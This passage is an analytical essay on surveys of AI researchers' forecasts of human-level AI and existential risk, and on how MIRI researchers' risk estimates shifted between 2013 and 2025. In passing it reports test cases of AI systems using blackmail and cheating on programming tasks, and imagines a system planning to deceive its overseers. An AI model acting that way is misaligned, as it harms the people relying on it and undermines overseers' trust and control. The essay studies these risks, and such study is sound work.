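Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These risk estimates are therefore conditional on such a machine existing and have no end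 date, unlike the 2008 figure.

Across all respondents, the median dates for human-level AI were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Bostrom cited both dates in his book but doubted the later one. Müller and Bostrom summarized the 50% date as 2040 to 2050 because the two groups of working AI researchers both gave 2050. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was 75%.

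On average, respondents gave a 31% chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. Only "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe, and it accounted for 18 of the 31 percentage points.

| Group | Responses | Median date for a 50% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
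| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The overall risk figure mostly reflects the mix of respondents. People from the conferences gave 115 of the 170 responses and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 22% on average, while the other two groups averaged about 7%.

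The table only partly supports the idea that people fear AI when they think it is close. The AGI group had the earliest date and the highest risk estimate, and the groups with the latest date had the lowest estimates. But the philosophy conference's risk estimate was more than twice as high as that of the most-cited researchers, and its date was only two years earlier, which can hardly explain the difference.

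Views about what happens after human-level AI could explain more of the difference. The AGI group gave superintelligence a 90% chance of following within 30 years, while the most-cited researchers gave it 50%. Suppose that every existential catastrophe from AI requires superintelligence, and that superintelligence arrives within those 30 years or never. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of superintelligence then gives the risk if superintelligence arrives, which is 27% for the AGI group (24 / 90) and 16% for the most-cited researchers (8 / 50). This reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from 3 to 1.7. The calculation is rough because it mixes means with medians, but it suggests that the groups disagreed partly about whether machines would go far beyond human ability, and less than the table implies about how dangerous such machines would be.

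The most-cited group had only 29 researchers, so one person switching from 0% to 100% would move its average by more than three points. The gap between 6% and 8% in the table therefore means little, but the gap between 8% and 24% is more reliable because it would take about five such switches to close it.

Non-response is a bigger worry. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more responses. Two were from most-cited researchers, who gave earlier dates than was typical of their group, so there was no sign that non-respondents expected AI later. But three people are too few to settle the matter, and Müller and Bostrom reported this check only for dates.

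Their averages also omit anyone who answered "never". For the 90% date, 28 people, or one in six, gave that answer, so 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of everyone's views.

Muehlhauser considered the most-cited researchers the only group in any survey up to early 2016 that avoided three common problems. Other surveys had mostly reached people who were not AI scientists, were already enthusiastic about human-level AI, or were not chosen by an objective standard. The group he preferred also gave one of the lowest risk estimates.

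MIRI appears to have mixed up two of the survey's groups in its 2016 FAQ. The dates it attributed to 29 leading scientists are, in the published survey, the answers of the philosophy conference's participants. The scientists' own date for a 90% chance was 2070, not 2080. MIRI's researchers thought AI might well arrive after 2080, so they were further from the leading scientists on late dates than they believed.

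### Machine learning researchers in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation offered payment and mentioned only progress in the field, as Grace explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017). People did not know the survey would ask about AI risk, so they could not decide whether to take part based on their views about it.

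Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the question closest to the earlier survey's, the median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2057, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%, compared with 20% for an extremely good one. These estimates again assume that such machines will exist.

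A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, misread the figure and reported that 5% of the experts had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which discusses a later survey, warned against this misreading, which makes researchers sound much less worried than they were.

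The 5% from these researchers is a median, while the 8% from the most-cited researchers is a mean, so the lower figure doesn't show that the first group was less worried. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

Later surveys gave similar results. In a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10% for all three versions of a question about extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

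The researchers' dates depended heavily on wording. Those who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years. Those who instead estimated the chance of it existing in 40 years gave a median of 30%. When researchers first answered questions about particular jobs, and then one about machines that could do every occupation, the median rose to 90 years. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the 90-year estimate should have been no later than the 40-year one. Two groups can therefore seem to agree or disagree about dates because of how a question was phrased.

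Grace and colleagues also collected opinions on several of the premises behind MIRI's pessimism. They showed some respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Russell's point was that a capable machine whose goal omits something people care about may push that thing to an extreme, much as in the argument that values are fragile. The responses were mixed:

- 70% thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field.
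- 33% thought it harder than other problems in AI, 42% about as hard and 26% easier.
- 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems.
- Half thought it unlikely that AI doing nearly all research would make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years, and 29% thought it likely.

Most of these researchers therefore accepted that there was a problem but did not think it unusually hard or urgent, and many doubted that progress would suddenly accelerate. Their view of its urgency may well have come from the arrival dates they expected, since few people hurry to solve a problem of ordinary difficulty decades ahead.

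### LessWrong's readers

LessWrong's readers had seen more of Yudkowsky's arguments than almost anyone outside MIRI. *2014 Survey Results* reports that 1,503 people answered the community's survey that year. Their median date for the Singularity, a loose term for the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world, was 2090, decades later than most AI researchers' estimates. When asked which kind of global catastrophe was most likely, 16% chose unfriendly AI and 21% chose an engineered pandemic.

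The median answer under "P Global Catastrophic Risk" was 80%. This is almost certainly the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, since the question was worded that way in earlier years. On that reading, the median risk from all causes was about 20%. It would also explain why people who gave higher numbers were less supportive of MIRI's mission, a result that puzzled the survey's organizers.

The organizers published more than a hundred correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.1, but none between the date of the Singularity and the risk of catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the two were unrelated, because a few extremely distant dates could have hidden a correlation and the risk question covered every kind of disaster. Reading MIRI's arguments evidently did not convince most people that AI was the most likely disaster, though those who stayed on the site presumably found the arguments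 more persuasive than those who left did.

### How much of the gap dates could explain

The 2016 survey's median date of 2057 is nine years later than 2048, the date most MIRI researchers roughly accepted. Its 5% risk estimate is less than a tenth of 65%, the low end of Muehlhauser's range.

The illustrative model of preparation time assumes steady progress and a solution that always works. In this model, nine more years of preparation lower a 65% risk to 54%, and lowering it from 65% to 5% would take about 128 more years. Unless preparation is far more productive than this, most of the gap between the risk estimates must come from something other than different arrival dates.

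Some of the difference comes from selection. Muehlhauser was describing people who worried about superintelligence, so his figures were bound to be high, while Grace and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two conferences. Selection can also affect dates. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public forecasts, AGI researchers writing since 2000 gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. Surveys also tended to produce dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Someone who thinks AI is both close and dangerous has more reason to join the debate than someone who thinks it is neither, so the two beliefs could be correlated among people who speak publicly even if they are unrelated in the field as a whole.

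The questions also differed. Muehlhauser's range covered only extinction and assumed superintelligence, while the 2016 question covered any extremely bad outcome and assumed human-level AI. The two 5% medians aren't equivalent either, because only the 2016 figure is conditional.

Small changes in wording can double an estimate. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* reported a median estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe from people failing to control AI, but only 5% for human extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain why the more specific cause got the higher estimate. A factor of two matters when comparing 8% with 18%, but it is far too small to explain a gap between 5% and 65%.

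None of this shows which group was right. Working AI researchers knew more about the technology, but many had thought little about what would happen after it surpassed people, a question MIRI's researchers had considered for years.

A dispute from late 2016 is the clearest example of people agreeing about dates but not about danger. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and another 25% chose "never". Etzioni published the results under a headline that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that the experts were worried, and mentioned that Russell had taken part in the survey, in which he had chosen "more than 25 years".

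## How the risk estimates moved as expected dates came closer, 2016 to 2026

While the surveys compare different people at about the same time, MIRI's later history allows a rough comparison of the same people over time, because its researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner after 2016. If expected dates did not affect how dangerous they thought superintelligence was, their conditional risk estimates should have stayed the same. Yudkowsky's estimate rose a great deal, but there is much less evidence of a rise among his colleagues. Too many other things changed in those years to attribute the rise to dates alone.

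### AlphaGo and MIRI's shorter timelines

In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people occasionally asked him for signs that little time remained, and that this was one, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or robotic cars. AlphaGo relied on deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that programmers write, and it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. The result alarmed Yudkowsky because it suggested that human intelligence is not very complicated and that current methods were touching on its foundations, though he did not conclude that deep learning would itself lead to superintelligence.

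He still did not expect AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that March. He bet several thousand dollars against it and lost. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that AlphaGo tended to win games that had looked even to human players. He later noted that AlphaGo's defeat in the fourth game had partly invalidated the post. One LessWrong reader who worked on machine learning thought AlphaGo should bring anyone's dates forward "very little", arguing that Go is a toy problem that leaves out hardware, laws and economics.

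MIRI's forecasts changed less. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff reported that they now considered shorter timelines more likely. AlphaGo had needed surprisingly few new ideas, money and talent were entering the field, and groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI, roughly human-level AI, their stated goal. MIRI's researchers still disagreed about dates. Together they gave a "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not existing by 2035, though they considered an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

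MIRI gave no risk estimate in that update, but it treated time as valuable. It planned to keep some of its research private, partly because publishing might bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment. It also thought that a major research effort lasting several years might be necessary, and "not too far off from sufficient". This implies that MIRI saw some hope of solving the problem if AGI arrived late enough.

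### A bet on the year 2030

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered his fears fanciful. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan would win if any biological humans were still alive on the Earth's surface.

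The bet also works as a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so agreeing to pay back double doesn't necessarily mean giving even odds that the world would end within 13 years. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. Someone who expected the world to end could have made the same bet more cheaply by borrowing at a lower rate.

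Yudkowsky said the idea for the bet began as a joke. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted to put Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but added that having the world last until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for. That suggests he felt the danger was close, but it does not give a probability.

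Another bet was a closer test of his view of conditional risk. A commenter reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 if someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. The odds suggest that Yudkowsky put the chance of that combination at no more than about 1%. They don't show how likely he thought people were to solve alignment first, which accounts for most of the uncertainty about the conditional risk.

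### What safety researchers answered in 2017 and 2021

In September 2017, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would see more than a 10% chance that the future permanently loses much of its value because researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem.

He tested this in May 2021. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, reported 44 responses from about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been, but they named different causes:

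- humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research";
- AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

The median answers were 20% and 30%. On the first question, only 11 of the 19 researchers (58%) at the organizations in Bensinger's prediction gave more than 10%, while he had predicted 80%. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have been less confident.

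The first question is directly relevant to preparation time. To explain what "enough" research meant, Bensinger suggested imagining 10,000 top researchers, running as software copies of human brains, who work on safety for 200 years of their own time before AGI arrives. The 20% is therefore roughly the risk that such an effort would remove, compared with 30% for misaligned AI altogether. The two medians may not come from the same people, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but most respondents evidently thought a huge head start would help a lot. Some doubted that it would be enough. One, who answered 10% and 12%, pointed out that the people who build AGI might not apply the research.

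Of the 17 MIRI staff who received the survey, five responded and identified themselves as MIRI staff. On the question about misaligned AI, they answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Their median was 70% and their mean 80%, compared with a median of 30% among all respondents. The estimates are unconditional, have no end date, and cover any drastic loss of value, including futures in which people survive.

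Three of the five answers fall within the 65% to 85% range that Muehlhauser had reported for worried people in 2015. The two sets of figures measure different things, and he may have been describing different people from those who answered in 2021. Still, if the shift to earlier expected dates over those six years had sharply raised everybody's risk estimates, the median answer at MIRI would probably have been higher than 70%.

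### "Death with dignity"

Yudkowsky's outlook had become much bleaker by then. On 1 April 2022 he proposed in a LessWrong post that, since humanity was not going to survive, people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He wrote that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He also recalled in the post that the chance had seemed to be around 50% during the years when he worked hardest.

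He measured dignity by the odds of survival, and each doubling of the odds added one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second change is far larger in percentage points. He wanted to give people a reason to keep working when no project looked likely to save them. The calculation also explains why he had pushed himself hardest earlier, when the same improvement in the odds would have made the most difference.

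The date made many readers wonder whether he was serious. Bensinger explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the title and one answer were jokes but the pessimism was real. He said the "0%" was loose language for a very low number. He also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%, citing his survey.

The same comment gives a short history of Soares's estimates. In 2014 the Financial Times paraphrased him as seeing only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him and some important people in the field seemed to understand the problem. For a while he put the chance of success in double digits. His estimate fell again when the political situation worsened, and when he decided that those people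 understood the problem less well than he had thought.

Soares was therefore about as pessimistic in 2014, before AlphaGo, as the most pessimistic respondents were in 2021. Bensinger says that Soares changed his mind twice in between because of how he expected people to behave, and doesn't mention the arrival date.

### How much the dates can explain

If Yudkowsky went from about 50% to nearly certain of disaster, having less time could be part of the reason. The illustrative model of preparation time gives a rough idea of how large a part. Suppose that in 2013 he saw a 50% chance of survival, with superintelligence 22 years away and a finished solution sure to work. That implies a research pace *k* of about 0.032. By 2022 nobody has solved the problem and the remaining time has shrunk:

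| Time left in 2022 | Risk if research continues at the same pace |
|---|---|
| 13 years (arrival still in 2035) | 66% |
| 5 years | 85% |
| 4 months | 99% |

If 13 years remained, he could reach 99% only by deciding that research was about forty times slower than he had thought, or that nobody would use a solution properly. Nobody at MIRI calculated the risk this way, and a different model would give different figures. But only an extraordinary change in the expected date would produce the whole rise, and Yudkowsky had already expected human-level AI around 2035 when he was more hopeful.

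Yudkowsky himself gave a different explanation. In September 2021, while answering questions from an anonymous group, he called the situation "incredibly grim" (Yudkowsky 2021, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*). When someone asked whether the main reason was technical or social, he replied, "Technical difficulties." He thought that even if the leading projects cooperated, they could not align a system powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one three months or two years later.

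He did not expect "very long timelines", but he doubted that a delay would help. When someone suggested stirring up public fear to slow the research down, he asked what the extra time would be for "if we all die at the end". Yet in the same conversation he described the remaining time as a common resource that AI researchers use up whenever they publish, and he wanted companies to let researchers keep their discoveries secret.

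These remarks can be reconciled. Yudkowsky thought alignment now depended on a "miracle", meaning some unexpected way in which his understanding of the problem proved too gloomy. He thought extra years would be worthless without one, but that if one occurred, people would still need time to turn it into a working system. In 2013 he had wanted AI to arrive twenty years later because he expected safety research to advance step by step in the meantime, but by 2021 he no longer saw which steps to take.

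### Failed research and opaque machines

MIRI's research had not obviously been failing in 2016. The institute graded its progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI published the grades beside its predictions:

| Research area | 2015 predicted | 2015 result | 2016 predicted | 2016 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logic and mathematics | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
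| Reasoning about smarter successors | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating errors | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Progress was at least as good as predicted in the first three areas. It fell short in the two areas closest to the practical danger: giving an AI the right values and making sure people could correct it, which includes the shutdown button problem. MIRI graded its own work, so the differences between areas are more informative than the grades themselves.

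In 2017 the institute started a new and mostly private line of research. By 2020 MIRI was spending more than four times its 2016 budget of $1.75 million. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was its execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

Deep learning made MIRI more pessimistic because Soares and his colleagues had wanted the project to provide foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. A network trained this way may perform well without anyone understanding how it works. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had already feared that poorly understood methods might be good enough to produce a superintelligence but not to align one. As deep learning succeeded, this outcome looked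 increasingly likely, and MIRI had failed to find an alternative.

In the 2021 conversation, for example, Yudkowsky expected that when a company needed to know whether its AI was plotting to kill everyone, researchers would be able to offer only an interesting pattern from somewhere inside the network.

Expected dates still mattered to the decision to stop. Soares wrote that MIRI had lost hope partly because it was "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be". The same rate of progress might have been acceptable if MIRI had expected AI in 2120. Soares's statement is MIRI's plainest acknowledgement that its hopes depended on both the difficulty of the problem and the time available.

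According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI leaders Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That is close to saying the problem is beyond human ability, a view their writing from 2013 and 2014 does not support. Extra time would still be useful, since enhancing human intelligence would take years.

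The behavior of AI companies also made Yudkowsky more pessimistic, though he ranked it second. In the 2022 post he imagined researchers warning a company's managers that its system might be planning to deceive them, and the managers carrying on because the evidence was uncertain and competitors were close behind. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Competition can leave no time to use a solution, which lowers *c* in the illustrative model and raises the risk even if research goes well. Soares's history suggests that the companies' behavior mattered more to him than to Yudkowsky.

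### Barnett and Baker on deep learning and dates

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. In 2025 he questioned whether deep learning explained MIRI's pessimism. A LessWrong user had remarked on how well a nineteenth-century book anticipated modern fears of AI. Barnett replied that if people could foresee the main arguments then, those arguments could not depend much on the technical details of today's systems. He distinguished the claim that disaster is possible, which needs little evidence, from the claim that it is likely.

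Barnett said that Yudkowsky had warned of a significant risk for many years, but had begun arguing mainly for a high probability only "around the time deep learning emerged". Garrett Baker, another commenter, objected that Barnett was confusing the overall risk with the risk if AI came soon. Someone can believe on general grounds that AI would be very dangerous if it came soon, while doubting that it will. If AI systems then do unexpectedly well on tests, an early arrival looks more likely, so that person's overall risk estimate rises even though their opinion of early AI has not changed.

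Baker's point relies on the conditional risk being an average over possible arrival dates. Suppose someone puts the risk at 95% if superintelligence comes early and 40% if it comes late. If they give an early arrival a 30% chance, their overall risk is 56.5% (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40). If they raise that chance to 90% and keep the other two estimates the same, the overall risk rises to 89.5%.

Barnett answered that people who attribute a high risk estimate to short timelines probably mean that AI is now likely to come from deep learning, which they consider riskier than the methods a slower path would have produced. He added that people who always expected AI to come eventually shouldn't become more pessimistic merely because time is passing. His explanation uses the same arithmetic, with "deep learning" and "some other method" replacing "early" and "late". Since early AI was almost certain to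 use deep learning, it is very hard to tell from the history of the estimates which explanation is right.

Baker and Barnett each had some evidence for their account of what Yudkowsky had argued and when. Baker noted that a search of Arbital, the site where Yudkowsky explained alignment in the 2010s, found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function". This shows that the old arguments did not rely on neural networks, but it doesn't show how probable Yudkowsky thought disaster was. He published no percentage in those years. His recollection of about 50% fits Barnett's account better than Baker's, but his remark about "doom time" in 2013 fits Barnett's account less well. Elsewhere at MIRI, Soares's estimate of a 5% chance of success dates from 2014 and Muehlhauser's range from 2015. Both came after deep learning's first major successes in 2012, so they don't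 refute Barnett either.

Another commenter, taking a middle position, thought that someone in the nineteenth century could reasonably have put the risk above 5% but not above 50%, and that details of how AI works could then raise or lower that estimate.

### The 2025 book and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Their thesis depends on the techniques and understanding available, not on a date, so they could be equally confident whether they expected superintelligence in two years or in thirty, provided that people had learned little in the meantime.

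The condition also makes the book's claim narrower than older estimates such as Muehlhauser's, which covered any superintelligence and so included the possibility that people would first invent a safer kind of AI or come to understand the existing kind. Someone in 2013 could have put the overall risk at 50% while being nearly certain of disaster if people used methods they didn't understand. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from answering a different question.

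In her *Asterisk* review of their book, Clara Collier accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to learn from the past fifteen years. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 consisted of hand-written programs, and for years he doubted that neural networks would achieve much, which he has admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks, yet Collier found that he and Soares "come to the exact same conclusions they always have". She thought the shift to neural networks might well be good news, since today's most capable systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking.

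Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that the choice of method was never central. In Sabien's account, Yudkowsky made some wrong guesses about which methods would succeed, but his case relied on how powerful a system is and how precisely anyone can set its goals. Yudkowsky had considered alignment hard even for a machine built from parts that people thoroughly understood, and deep learning made it harder because developers grow these systems rather than design them. Sabien compared this with playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict the program's moves.

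The reply explains how the conclusion could still hold after the technology changed, but it is less helpful on whether the new technology should have changed anyone's confidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) pressed that question in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world.

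Barnett and colleagues rejected the book's comparison between evolution and the training of an AI. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every part of the network that produces the AI's behavior. They thought training was more like raising a child, since someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

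The book's online appendix lists cases of AIs using blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and praising Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares took these as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answered that people do everything on the list. They also complained that when a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this as weak evidence because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

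Some readers defended the book. One argued that the worst behavior might not appear until systems are very capable, so it is unreasonable to ask to see it first. This argument has some merit, but it makes it hard to say what evidence before a disaster would count against the theory. Another reader pointed out that an AI does not need alien motives to be dangerous, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too. This is a good answer to the claim that AI misbehavior is merely human.

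Yudkowsky's estimate rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, so the charge that he never changed his mind isn't quite right. Going from 50% to 99% requires evidence that is 99 times as likely if humanity is doomed as if it isn't. Three independent pieces of bad news, each between four and five times as likely in a doomed world, would be enough. But candidates such as failed research, opaque systems and reckless companies are not independent, and the calculation leaves no room for good news. If opaque networks count as evidence for danger, networks that understand instructions and usually follow them should count at least a little against it. The critics' best point is that nearly all the movement in his estimate was upward.

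### Bostrom's later views

Bostrom's estimates are harder to trace, because most of the available evidence is viewers' accounts of his interviews. In one interview he said that society still paid slightly too little attention to the dangers of AI, but that he now worried it might come to pay too much and never build advanced AI, which he thought would be tragic. A viewer concluded that his estimate of the risk must have fallen. Another viewer pointed out that in the interview with Liv Boeree he had said his estimate had risen and that he expected AI somewhat earlier than before.

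Both changes are consistent with a link between earlier expected dates and higher risk estimates, but the higher risk estimate covered more than AI. His worry about overshooting also shows that someone can expect AI sooner, think the risk has grown, and still oppose giving up AI.

### Early dates with low risk estimates

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford of two separate mistakes. They had put the median arrival date more than 30 years away and the risk of ruin from superintelligence below 10%. He believed that these views had determined where most of the money went, including MIRI's chances of getting any. He invited people who had been there to prove him wrong, but would accept only evidence from before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when short timelines became respectable.

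His main examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra had estimated a median arrival date about 30 years away, and Carlsmith later put the risk at about 5%. But Carlsmith's figure was the unconditional risk of catastrophe by 2070, which factored in a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by then. If such AI was feasible, the risk was about 8%. That is still below 10%, so Yudkowsky's complaint about the funders applies to either figure.

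Some of the replies were stronger evidence against his account of the dates. One commenter, who had looked into timelines in 2017, reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's median was then 15 years, or about 2032. Another had asked eight FHI staff that year to draw their probability curves for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, while MIRI's researchers were reporting a medium-to-high chance that AGI would not exist by 2035.

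As a group, FHI staff expected AI at least as early as MIRI staff did but thought it far less likely to end in disaster. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, at least five FHI respondents put the risk from misaligned AI at around 10% to 15% and another put it at 40%, while the lowest answer from MIRI was 66%. The FHI staff who drew the curves in 2017 may not be the ones who answered the survey in 2021.
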